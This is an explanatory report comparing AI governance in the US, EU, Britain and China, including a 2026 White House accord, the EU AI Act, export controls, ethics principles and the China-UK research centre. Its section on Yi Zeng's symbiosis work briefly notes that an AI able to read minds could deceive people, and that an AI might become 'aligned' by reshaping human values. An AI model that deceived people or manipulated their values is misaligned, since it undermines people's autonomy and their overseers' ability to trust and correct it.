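The main voluntary commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Later reports list xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, under its owner, SpaceX. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general, and Trump ordered federal agencies that same day to adopt the term.

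*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. It also refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Trump described the document as "morally binding". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility. Basu sees it as formalising self-regulation after an alarming run of safety failures, a reading supported by the fact that it imposes no legal duty.

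The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, has to put the page into practice. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter in mid-October. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force told laboratories to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who once led the US financial markets regulator.

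Clayton may let the AI industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). American finance has a similar body, FINRA, which writes and enforces rules for stockbrokers. FINRA works because federal law makes brokers join and a public regulator supervises it. An AI body without compulsory membership and public supervision would be considerably weaker.

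On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on deadlines. Faisal (2026) writes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that each company must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an external auditor by 31 December. Stan (2026) writes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that control standards and board reviews follow in January. The companies will therefore have to choose their auditors before settling the standards those auditors will apply. Faisal adds that missing a deadline carries no penalty.

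These dates still matter because outsiders can now see whether a company has kept its promise. The quality of the audits is harder to judge. The companies choose and pay their auditors, as companies do for financial audits, but financial auditors face legal rules on independence and can be sued over bad work. An AI auditor that wants to keep its client might have little reason to report an unwelcome finding, unless the January standards give it one.

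### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act bases most of its duties on a system's intended use. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring and most software that infers employees' emotions at work. It allows high-risk uses, such as choosing between job applicants, deciding who gets credit and marking exams, but sets many conditions. The system's maker must manage the risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. In most cases the maker certifies its own compliance before sale, and national authorities check afterwards.

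Ordinary chatbots fall under a lighter tier of rules. Their makers mainly have to tell people that they are dealing with a machine and mark the content it generates. Spam filters and video games face no new requirements.

General-purpose models did not fit this scheme, because a model that can write poems, screen job applicants and find flaws in software has no single use. The Act has separate rules for them. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, though providers of open-weight models are exempt from some of the documentation requirements. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties. The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

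A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the pieces of text a model learns from. By this estimate, Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens, took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, nearly four times the EU's threshold. DeepSeek-V3, the model on which DeepSeek built its international reputation, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, probably a third of the threshold.

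This is a weakness because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from less computing. The Commission can partly remedy it by designating models below the threshold as systemic risks, but it must decide on each model individually, whereas the threshold applies automatically.

A provider whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. The provider must also test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, then reduce any serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives more detail. It lists four risks that companies should always assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both must still comply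 with the Act.

The Commission's AI Office supervises these models. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and, as a last resort, make a company withdraw a model from the market. The fine for breaking the rules on general-purpose models can reach 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The fine for a banned use can reach 35 million euros or 7 percent.

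In 2026 the EU postponed part of the Act, and it now takes effect in these stages:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | The original bans |
| August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | The duty to disclose that a chatbot is a machine; the Commission's power to fine makers of general-purpose models |
| December 2026 | Machine-readable marks on content from generative systems already on sale; a new ban on apps that make sexual images of people without their consent |
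| August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models that were on sale before August 2025 |
| December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit, originally due in August 2026 |
| August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside products such as toys, originally due in August 2027 |

Officials justified the delay by saying that the technical standards were late, so companies could not know exactly how to comply. Companies had also lobbied hard for more time. As a result, people rejected by an algorithm for a job or a loan will wait longest for the Act's protection, while the duties on frontier models stayed on schedule.

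### Britain's regulators and its testing institute

Britain's approach dates from a government white paper of March 2023, which asked existing regulators to apply five broad principles, including fairness and transparency, within their own fields. A bank that uses AI to decide on loans answers to the Financial Conduct Authority, and a company that makes a diagnostic tool answers to the medicines regulator. A company's duties usually depend on the activity, whether or not it involves AI.

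Britain's data protection regulator can fine a company up to 17.5 million pounds or 4 percent of its worldwide turnover. Ofcom, which enforces the Online Safety Act, can fine up to 10 percent, a higher share than the EU's AI Act allows for any violation. But Parliament designed the Online Safety Act mainly for social media and search engines, so it less clearly covers private conversations with chatbots. Ministers promised in February 2026 to close this gap.

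No British regulator is responsible for deciding whether a frontier model is safe to release. AISI comes closest, but it is a research body. Its staff question models on biology and chemistry, set them hacking tasks and look for ways around their safeguards. Developers often give AISI access before release so that they can fix problems early. AISI has no power to require this access or to block a release if a test goes badly. Its influence comes from the quality of its work and from developers' wish to stay on good terms with the government.

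This might change, because in October 2026 the government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026) writes in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. If Parliament passed it, the kind of testing that AISI does by consent would become compulsory without a separate AI law.

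The British government has been slow to settle on a broader plan. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, found that it was struggling in October to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that by 2 December the government had decided to seek common international safeguards through its G20 presidency in 2027 before introducing a dedicated law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, supports the attempt to agree on international safeguards but thinks it needs both the United States and China.

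On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave the BBC another reason to delay a British AI law, arguing that it could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*).

There is some evidence for this worry. Apple and Meta both delayed AI features in the EU in 2024 and blamed its rules, though both launched them there the following year. Britain is a smaller market, so a company would lose less by staying away. But the danger depends on what the law requires. A British law that repeated duties companies already have in the EU would add little to their costs, so they would seem to have little reason to leave. Reynolds's argument is stronger against a law that let the government block a release. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the October clause, which would give one country power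 over AI companies everywhere.

### What Washington asks of its allies

American policy imposes far more obligations on foreign trade than on AI at home. Under the Action Plan, the United States asks allies to buy American and to help keep advanced technology from China. The export programme offers them "full-stack" packages of chips, data centres, models and applications. Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025) describes the other half of the policy as constant vigilance against foreign adversaries, through export controls, protection of intellectual property and national security screening. A country that buys the whole package would find it expensive to switch to Chinese suppliers later, which is presumably one reason the United States offers it.

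Export controls on chips are the most forceful part of American AI governance. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to China. The main test currently multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation, and chips that score 4,800 or more need a licence. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800. Nvidia then designed a slower chip for China, the H20, which scores about 2,400. The rules also apply to companies outside the United States, because they cover many chips that factories in Taiwan and elsewhere make with American technology.

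Washington has not applied the controls consistently. In April 2025 it began to require a licence for the H20 as well, then allowed sales that summer in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, which has about the same score as the H100, to approved Chinese customers in return for a 25 percent share. That made it harder to ask allies to give up their own sales for the sake of security. The Dutch government, for instance, does not let the Dutch company ASML sell China its most advanced machines for printing the finest circuits on chips.

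Pax Silica, a State Department initiative that began in late 2025, tries to organise these requests into a coalition. Its founding *Pax Silica Declaration* calls a reliable supply chain "indispensable to our mutual economic security". In June 2026, 35 countries signed a looser statement on AI opportunity, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean counts 24 member countries plus the EU and Taiwan, and reports criticism that the group is unfocused, non-binding and centred on the United States. It also leaves out Canada and Mexico.

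On 15 November, the United States went further with a smaller group, signing the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. According to a wire report that quotes the State Department, Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), the signatories undertake to protect sensitive technology, including chips, software, materials and knowledge, and critical infrastructure such as ports, energy networks and communications. Five working groups are to turn this into practical cooperation.

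The declaration commits its signatories to much less than its scope suggests. It has no common list of controlled technologies and no binding system of export restrictions, according to *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网). Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign within days, although some EU members feared that such broad rules could limit Europe's freedom to regulate technology. They could have some grounds for concern if Washington uses one of the five working groups, on "pro-innovation policy frameworks", to argue for lighter regulation. Beijing responded that countries should not draw ideological lines in AI or form closed and exclusive circles.

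The signature matters more immediately to Britain because it has agreed to protect "knowledge", among other things, from "hostile actors", and British scientists regularly share knowledge with Chinese colleagues.

### One chatbot in four cities

Suppose a company with a worldwide turnover of 20 billion euros launches the same chatbot in Beijing, Brussels, London and Washington. Training the underlying model took 2 × 10^26 operations, above both the EU's threshold and California's. The company has signed the White House Accord, does business in California and holds any licences a foreign firm needs in China.

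| | What the maker must do before launch | What the chatbot may not say | Who can order changes | Who tests for dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | Pass tests of its content and file with the CAC | Anything under the 31 risks in the national standard, including political ones | The CAC | Nobody by law; state-backed institutes do so voluntarily |
| Brussels | Notify the Commission, document the model, and assess and reduce serious risks | What EU or national law bans, such as Holocaust denial in Germany | The Commission for the model; national regulators for the chatbot | The company, by law; the Commission can run its own tests |
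| London | Assess risks to personal data, and risks from illegal content if the Online Safety Act applies | Illegal material, such as encouragement of terrorism | Ofcom and the data protection regulator, each in its own field | AISI, if the company agrees |
| Washington | Get no federal approval; publish a risk plan and a report on the model under California law | Very little beyond general law, such as the law on child abuse images | Courts, the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general | The company and, by agreement, the federal testing centre CAISI; outside auditors under the Accord |

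The difference shows when a user asks a chatbot what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989. In China, a company whose chatbot answers frankly could lose its regulatory filing. In the United States, the European Union and Britain, regulators have no say in the answer, although an American agency might decline to buy a chatbot it thought politically biased.

The other user asks for help hacking into a power station's computers. EU law requires the company to have already tested the model for this ability. In Britain, AISI has probably tested for it. In the United States, a California law requires the company at least to have published how it assesses such risks. China's filing tests may not cover this ability, so a model that passed them could still get the company into trouble with EU regulators.

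If the company entirely neglects its duties on dangerous capabilities, the Commission could fine it up to 600 million euros, and California could seek up to 1 million dollars for each violation. Britain and the US federal government have no specific fine for such neglect, and the Accord has no penalties.

Some of these contrasts are matters of law. Only China requires filing and approved political answers, and only the EU among the four makes dangerous-capability testing a legal duty that a regulator can enforce with large fines. Other contrasts depend on enforcement. China's content standard is formally only a recommendation, but the filing requirement gives it force. The Commission has been able to fine makers of general-purpose models only since August 2026, so its powers are still largely untested. Regulators can act faster under older laws. In March 2023, before the AI Act existed, Italy's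 data protection authority used privacy law to order OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data through ChatGPT, and OpenAI withdrew the service from Italy for about a month while it made changes.

Divisions within the West are at least as deep as some of its differences with China. The United States is also divided internally, with California's law on frontier models closer to the EU's than to any White House policy. Britain is aligned with the United States on supply chains and, for now, on legislation, but its data protection law still closely resembles the EU's.

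### Whether Bradford's three models still fit

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, gave the best-known account of these differences in *Digital Empires* (2023), which describes three models. The American model is driven by the market and is based on greater trust in companies and free speech than in government. The Chinese model is driven by the state, which uses technology to strengthen the economy and the Party's control. The European model is driven by rights and makes governments responsible for protecting individuals and democracy from powerful companies.

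China still fits Bradford's description well. Its rules on political content are hard to explain in any other way, and the state also sets the targets for growth. The companion rules of 2026 are a partial exception, but they don't contradict the description, because a state can want to protect children as well as keep control.

Bradford's label for the American model now describes only half of American policy. Washington leaves companies fairly free in what they build and say at home, and the Accord and the campaign against state laws are what one would expect from a government that trusts the market. But it intervenes heavily in whom companies may supply abroad, controlling chip exports and taking a 25 percent share of Nvidia's sales to China. Rivalry with China explains these measures better than Bradford's model does.

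The EU's approach has changed too. The AI Act began largely as a law about how algorithms affect people who apply for jobs, loans or benefits, but the EU postponed those "high-risk" rules in 2026. The duties in force for frontier models are closer to the safety rules for aircraft or medicines. The EU's approach can still be called rights-based, since the new ban on sexual images made without consent clearly protects individual rights. That description would fit much less well if the EU postponed the high-risk rules again before December 2027.

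Britain, which does not match any of the three, leaves companies almost as free as the United States does, keeps European-style data rights, and has put unusual effort into a state institute that can examine frontier models but cannot issue orders about them.

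## Whether Chinese and Western values on AI differ

Chinese and Western governments have published similar ethical principles for AI, although they regulate it very differently. Four of the best-known sets came out within ten weeks of each other in 2019. All four call for AI that is fair, respects privacy, stays under control and benefits society, and none is legally binding.

The first was the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, from an expert group that advised the European Commission. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI principles on 22 May. Three days later the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute, released the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*. The Chinese science ministry's expert committee followed on 17 June with its governance principles for "responsible AI".

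The two Chinese sets of principles differ in official standing. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the drafting of the 15 Beijing principles, which Tsinghua and Peking universities endorsed. TechNode (2019) noted that the State Council had neither written nor endorsed them, though the science ministry, which backs BAAI, had very likely approved them. Zeng hoped they would reach foreign readers, and Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019) quotes him on "our willingness to create a dialogue with the international society". The June principles are closer to government policy because they came from a committee that the ministry had set up to advise it. Zeng was also a member of that committee.

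China has also accepted much of the Western wording directly. In June 2019 it joined the rest of the G20 in endorsing AI principles drawn from the OECD's.

### Fairness, privacy and control

| | China's governance principles | EU expert guidelines | OECD principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Equal opportunity; eliminate bias and discrimination; narrow regional gaps | Share benefits and costs justly; avoid unfair bias; let people contest decisions | Non-discrimination, equality and social justice |
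| Privacy | A right to know and to choose; no illegal collection of data | A fundamental right, with limits on who may see the data | Privacy and data protection |
| Human control | Systems that people can control, audit and trace | Human oversight, with the power to override a system | Safeguards such as a "capacity for human determination" |
| Harmony | Harmony between humans and machines | No such term; the nearest is societal and environmental well-being | No such term; the nearest is inclusive growth and well-being |

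*Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (2021), by Pascale Fung and Hubert Etienne, compares China's AI governance principles with the EU guidelines. They argue that principles which look similar can have different meanings and serve different goals. For example, they contrast the two on fairness, where the Chinese committee asks developers to eliminate bias only "as much as possible".

That contrast comes from a translation. The qualifying phrase is in the English version of *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that China Daily carried, but not in the Chinese original, which tells developers to eliminate bias and discrimination. DigiChina's translation also leaves the phrase out. On paper, the Chinese demand is therefore stricter than that of the EU guidelines, which ask developers to remove discriminatory bias from their data "where possible".

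According to the Berggruen Institute's *Ethics in Digital Governance*, the Chinese computer scientist Yao Xin told a forum in Hangzhou that there are several ways to measure fairness, that they can conflict with each other, and that making a model fairer can make it less accurate. Nobody could therefore meet a fairness requirement literally, and Western engineers would face the same choices as Chinese ones.

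The EU guidelines and the Chinese principles differ more clearly on what people can do about an unfair decision. Under the EU guidelines, people should be able to challenge it and obtain redress. The Chinese principles call for a system of accountability but do not mention appeals. China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 narrowed this gap. At the same forum, the legal scholar Xu Ke listed protections people should have against automated decisions, including an explanation, a right to refuse and human intervention.

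Fung and Etienne find that the Chinese privacy principle protects people from companies but not from the state. The wording supports them, because the committee opposes the "illegal" collection of personal information, which excludes anything the law lets the police collect. The EU guidelines treat privacy as a fundamental right, and in EU law such rights bind public authorities as well as companies, though governments keep wide exceptions for national security.

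The texts agree most on human control. The 2019 Chinese principles call for AI to be "controllable" but don't specify who should control it. The committee's 2021 ethical norms went further, giving users the right to decline an AI service, leave it at any time and stop the system. These rights are quite close to what the EU group meant by human oversight.

### "Human rights" and "societal security"

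Under the first of China's governance principles, in DigiChina's translation, AI development should rest on "the premise of safeguarding societal security and respecting human rights". "Human rights" is easy to misread here, because the committee wrote *renlei quanyi* (人类权益), which means something like "the rights and interests of humankind", instead of *renquan* (人权), the usual Chinese term for human rights.

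Four years later, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs used the same phrase in its *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), this time with the official English translation "the rights and interests of humanity". This translation is more accurate but also weaker, because it is not obvious that one person can assert an interest of humanity as a whole against a government.

A single noun is limited evidence about values. China's constitution has promised since 2004 to respect *renquan* (human rights), yet the state has continued to jail critics. The Beijing AI Principles also call for respect for human "privacy, dignity, freedom, autonomy, and rights". But the repetition in 2023 suggests a settled formula, so a Western negotiator who reads "human rights" in an English draft should check the Chinese text.

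The other half of the phrase is *shehui anquan* (社会安全), or "societal security". China Daily and the Foreign Ministry both translate it as "social security", which most English readers take to mean pensions and benefits. The Chinese term refers to the safety of society, and officials can readily take it to include public order. The EU and OECD texts do not pair rights with any such condition.

The Chinese principles pair rights with security but do not specify which gives way when the two conflict, or who decides. European governments also restrict rights for the sake of public security, but they must show that a restriction is necessary and proportionate, and a court can rule against them.

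### What Zeng means by symbiosis

Harmony has no direct counterpart in the Western texts. The Beijing principles link it to the slogan "Optimizing Symbiosis" in a clause on international cooperation and the need for countries to avoid a "malicious AI race". On its own, the clause is an ordinary appeal for cooperation.

Zeng means considerably more by it. In the slides for a talk, *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, Zeng traces the idea to Confucian harmony, which covers relations within families and between countries, and extends it to relations between humans and AI. Preventing risks is the passive part of the work. The active part is to build AI that can live alongside people to the benefit of both. (Harmony has less attractive associations in China too. The Party made a "harmonious society" its goal in the 2000s, and internet users began to say that a censored post had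 "been harmonised".)

In *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI* (2023), Zeng, Enmeng Lu and Kang Sun argue that "human-centred" AI is too narrow an aim, because humans will probably not remain the most intelligent beings. In *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025), Zeng, Zhao and colleagues turn this into a programme for developers. They object to the common method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, because they think it teaches a system to follow rules without understanding them and will fail once the system is too clever for people to rate its answers.

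They want developers to work in two ways at once:

- From the inside, developers would give a system a sense of self, then the ability to tell itself from others, to work out what others think and want, and to feel empathy. It should then look after people without an instruction to do so.
- From the outside, developers would run automated tests that find where the system's values depart from people's, explain the cause and correct it. Humans would keep the final decision.

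According to the paper, the first part is not enough because a system that is good at understanding what people believe is also better able to deceive them.

There is still little evidence that a superintelligence that cares about others could be built. Zeng's group has made robots that recognise themselves in a mirror and a model that reproduces the rubber-hand illusion, in which a person comes to feel that a fake hand is their own, but both are a long way from such a system.

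Most controversially, Zeng and colleagues think human values must also adapt to a society shared with AI. An AI could then become "aligned" by changing what people want. Leaving the final decision to humans does not entirely solve this problem, because the AI would have helped to shape their values.

Symbiosis seems to be Zeng's position rather than the Chinese view of AI. The 2025 paper draws on the Ming dynasty philosopher Wang Yangming, but also on Descartes, Turing and OpenAI's definition of the alignment problem. The Montreal Declaration, a Canadian set of principles, had already included the well-being of "all sentient creatures". The Chinese government has not adopted Zeng's position. Its 2023 initiative is "people-centered" and calls for AI to always remain under human control.

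### What comparisons of many documents found

The wording of AI guidelines from around the world also suggests broad agreement. Yao reported that of 101 guidelines, 86 mention transparency and 82 mention justice and fairness.

In an earlier paper, *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2018), Zeng, Lu and Huangfu compared 27 sets of principles. They chose keywords for ten topics, such as privacy, safety and accountability, and used software to add words of similar meaning. They counted a document as covering a topic if it contained any of that topic's words, and only one document covered all ten. Companies wrote more about collaboration and less about privacy and security, while governments wrote significantly less about accountability than academic and non-profit groups did.

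These results provide little evidence about differences between China and the West, because the paper grouped documents by type of publisher, not by country, and its four government texts came from Japan, Britain and the EU. The method also has trouble distinguishing between meanings of the same word. The paper notes that "race" can refer to an arms race in one text and to racial bias in another.

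Hine and Floridi (2022), in *Artificial intelligence with American values and Chinese characteristics*, directly compared 16 American government documents from the Obama, Trump and Biden years with four Chinese national documents and 28 local Chinese plans. They calculated which words were unusually frequent in each document compared with the rest of the collection, then read the documents.

The Chinese documents emphasise innovation and industrial applications and barely mention the United States. The American documents are more emotional and focus more on the rival country. The full report of a US national security commission on AI mentions China 205 times.

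Hine and Floridi also found the Chinese texts more consistent, with seven key terms appearing in at least three quarters of them and no American term that common. But there were only four national Chinese documents, so a term had to appear in only three, and a word can recur much more easily in three plans from one government than in 12 documents from three administrations. The local plans are also consistent, but partly because officials copied. Hine and Floridi found more than 400 passages that closely match a single national plan, and wonder whether some local governments were only trying to satisfy a requirement.

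They explain the differences by the Protestant work ethic in America and Confucianism in China. This is the weakest part of their argument. By their own account, American AI policy changed markedly under three presidents in about five years, even though Protestantism did not change in that time. They also concede that Chinese leaders don't consistently follow Confucian ideas.

Their comparison of the word "trustworthy" is more useful. The EU group and the OECD call AI trustworthy if it respects human rights and serves the common good. Trump's executive order of December 2020 has the word in its title, but its text is about winning public trust so that agencies can use more AI. The US and the EU were using the same word for different aims, as China and the EU sometimes do.

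*Governing Artificial Intelligence in China and the European Union* (Roberts, Cowls and colleagues, 2021) compares the aims of China's and the EU's AI strategies and whom each should benefit. It finds that China's strategy prioritises innovation, with a later emphasis on "common prosperity", while the EU's tries to secure ethical outcomes by protecting fundamental rights.

### What the public thinks

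A cultural divide over AI should show up in public opinion, and at first sight it does. In 2024 the polling company Ipsos asked 23,685 adults in 32 countries whether AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks. In China 83 percent said they did, compared with 39 percent in the United States. Edelman, a public relations firm, surveyed about 33,000 people in 28 countries for its 2025 report on trust. In China 72 percent said they trusted AI, compared with 32 percent in the United States.

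But the gap may have more to do with wealth and growth than with anything particular to China. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. They found that 57 percent of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, compared with 39 percent in advanced economies. People who have seen technology raise their incomes quickly have good reason to expect more from it.

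Answers from China are also hard to interpret because respondents may be afraid to criticise something the government promotes. Political scientists have measured this fear with list experiments. Half the respondents get a list of harmless statements, and the other half get the same list plus one sensitive statement. Respondents say only how many statements they agree with. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.6, about 60 percent agree with the sensitive statement, but nobody has revealed their own answer to it. In 2024, Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick reported that support for the Communist Party was above 90 percent when they asked directly, but between 50 and 70 percent when they used list experiments.

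That suggests fear added 20 to 40 points to the direct answers. If it added as much to the Ipsos figure for China, the true figure would be between 43 and 63 percent, still above the American 39. On Edelman's question it would be between 32 and 52 percent, so the gap with the United States could disappear. Fear probably distorts answers about AI less, because AI is a much less dangerous subject than the Party. Censorship may also lead people to trust AI sincerely, because they rarely read about its failures, and no list experiment can correct for that.

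Sampling and answering habits also make the survey results harder to compare across countries. Ipsos warns that its online samples in China and several other countries are more urban, educated and affluent than the population. People in some cultures are also more likely to agree with any statement they are given, while people in others avoid the ends of a scale. Some of these habits would inflate Chinese enthusiasm and others would hide it. The surveys support the conclusion that Chinese city dwellers are more optimistic about AI than Americans, but they do not show that the two publics hold different values.

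### Facial recognition

Facial recognition is the clearest case of similar principles and different practice. In April 2019 the *New York Times* reported that Chinese police were using the technology to pick out Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, by their appearance. Police in one city, Sanmenxia, had run such checks 500,000 times in a month. Two months later the science ministry's committee told developers to eliminate discrimination. Its seven members included Yin Qi of Megvii, a leading facial recognition company. In October the United States put Megvii on an export blacklist over alleged abuses against Uyghurs, which the company disputed.

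Hine and Floridi believe that different cultures may interpret the same value in different ways, but that no interpretation of "human values" can justify the mass surveillance and detention of ethnic minorities. The Chinese government itself rejected ethnic discrimination in its 2023 initiative.

The Chinese public cares about facial privacy. In 2019 Guo Bing, a law lecturer, sued a safari park in Hangzhou that had begun requiring face scans from season-ticket holders. A court ordered the park to delete Guo's data and pay compensation. Since June 2025, Chinese rules have also barred companies from making face scans the only way to verify identity when another method would work.

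At about the same time as Guo's case, Ed Bridges, a resident of Cardiff, sued the South Wales Police for scanning faces in public. His complaint was much the same as Guo's, but Guo had sued a business. The Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that the force had acted unlawfully, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where. No Chinese court is known to have made a similar ruling against the police.

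Western practice has its own failures. In 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for a theft he had not committed, after facial recognition software matched his driving licence photo to an image of a shoplifter. Williams sued, and in 2024 the city agreed to restrict how its police use such matches. Western governments also disagree on regulation. The EU's AI Act bans most live facial recognition by police in public places, while the United States has no equivalent federal law.

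Opinion varies within the West too. In a 2019 survey of more than 6,600 internet users, 67 percent of Chinese respondents accepted facial recognition, compared with 50 percent in Britain, 48 percent in the United States and 38 percent in Germany. The 12-point gap between Britain and Germany is not much smaller than the 17-point gap between China and Britain.

### Misunderstanding or political conflict

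Some scholars conclude that people overstate the differences. Researchers from Cambridge and Beijing, including Zeng, argued in a joint 2020 paper that misunderstanding causes some of the mistrust. Hine and Floridi think the American and Chinese visions "need not be fundamentally incompatible". A good deal of evidence supports this view, including the G20 principles, the shared concern with human control and the mistranslation that made China look lax on bias.

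Others think the shared vocabulary hides a political conflict. Mathias Risse, a philosopher at Harvard, observes that Chinese data laws resemble the EU's on paper but uphold "the principle of party rule". In 2021 China signed a UNESCO recommendation under which governments should not use AI for mass surveillance. The recommendation does not seem to have changed what Chinese police do, which supports Risse's reading.

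The pattern of disagreement between China and the West on AI fits a political conflict much better than a cultural one. If the disagreements came from culture, they should appear across many subjects, and among scholars and the public as well as officials, but they mostly don't. Chinese and Western texts say similar things about biased hiring software, companies that misuse data and machines that escape control. They differ on surveillance, censorship and public order, where stronger individual rights would limit the Chinese state. A change of government policy could therefore narrow the gap faster than an explanation based on Confucianism would suggest.

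Zeng's advice has become more practical. Zeng (2020) proposed to the German Ethics Council that countries extend their common views and control their differences. According to Yenching Academy's *Zeng Yi* (2025), by November 2025 Zeng was warning that global governance of AI was at risk of failure, and recommended that countries agree on specific solutions instead of a single model for everyone. Zeng's example was technical standards that let different countries' privacy protections work together. Such standards could well succeed for data that companies hold, but they would be much harder to agree on for police cameras.

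## How the China-UK research centre worked

ChinUK was an attempt to reduce mistrust over AI by having Chinese and British scholars meet, translate each other's work and write together. Its partners were the Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where Zeng works, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge research centre on the effects of AI. ChinUK was small, and activity under its name seems to have stopped around 2021. Its most lasting result may be that Zeng and the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh still work together.

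### From the proposal to the launch

The personal links are older than the research centre. In May 2018 Huw Price, a philosopher and then academic director of the Leverhulme Centre, invited Zhe Liu, a philosopher at Peking University, to a UN meeting on trust in AI, according to a transcript from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. That November Peking University held a conference called "Building Trust for Beneficial AI".

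In April 2019, the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance set out the plan for ChinUK in *Establishing a China-UK Initiative for AI Ethics and Governance*. Zeng directs the centre, which belongs to the Institute of Automation. The plan had two lines of research. The first was to compare ethical principles from around the world, which Zeng's group had already begun with its study of 27 sets of principles. The second, much more ambitious, was to build technical models for safe and ethical AI.

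Price and a Cambridge colleague, Yang Liu, organised an invitation-only workshop in Cambridge on 11 and 12 July 2019. *Cross-Cultural Trust for Beneficial AI*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), lists the backers as the Leverhulme Centre, Jesus College's Intellectual Forum and CSER itself. Scholars came from British, Chinese and Japanese universities and from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it. Several of the scholars knew of, or had attended, events about the geopolitics of Chinese AI that excluded Chinese participants. Chinese scholars said that people in China tend to judge the whole West by the United States.

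ChinUK opened in Beijing on 4 November 2019. Price exchanged copies of a memorandum of understanding with Cheng-Lin Liu, vice-president of the Institute of Automation, according to the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *The Official Launch of ChinUK Centre for AI Ethics and Governance* (2019). ChinUK lists one official from each government at the ceremony: Anthony Myers, head of digital and cyber policy at the British embassy, and Xiuquan Li, deputy director of an AI research centre at China's science ministry. Neither was very senior. Their presence suggests that both governments were content with the project, but not that either had adopted it as policy.

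Price stepped back in 2021 to become honorary director, and Ó hÉigeartaigh succeeded him as co-director alongside Zeng.

### Money, staff and legal form

ChinUK does not appear to have published a budget, accounts or the text of its memorandum. The Leverhulme Centre had a £10 million grant from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity, according to the University of Cambridge's *Artificial Intelligence governance, ethics, and foresight*. The grant supported all of the centre's work, and ChinUK's share is not public.

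It is also unclear whether ChinUK had any employees of its own. It named six research fellows, all from Zeng's institute, and six "collaborating fellows" with posts elsewhere. One collaborating fellow was Pascale Fung, who later co-wrote *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science*, which compares Chinese and EU principles.

The centre's legal form is also unpublished, but the evidence points to a partnership rather than a separate organisation. TU Wien's biographical page *Yi Zeng* places ChinUK at the Institute of Automation, and the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance treats it as one of its own initiatives with foreign partners. A memorandum of understanding usually records what the parties intend without binding them, so a centre based on one is easy to start and easy to let lapse.

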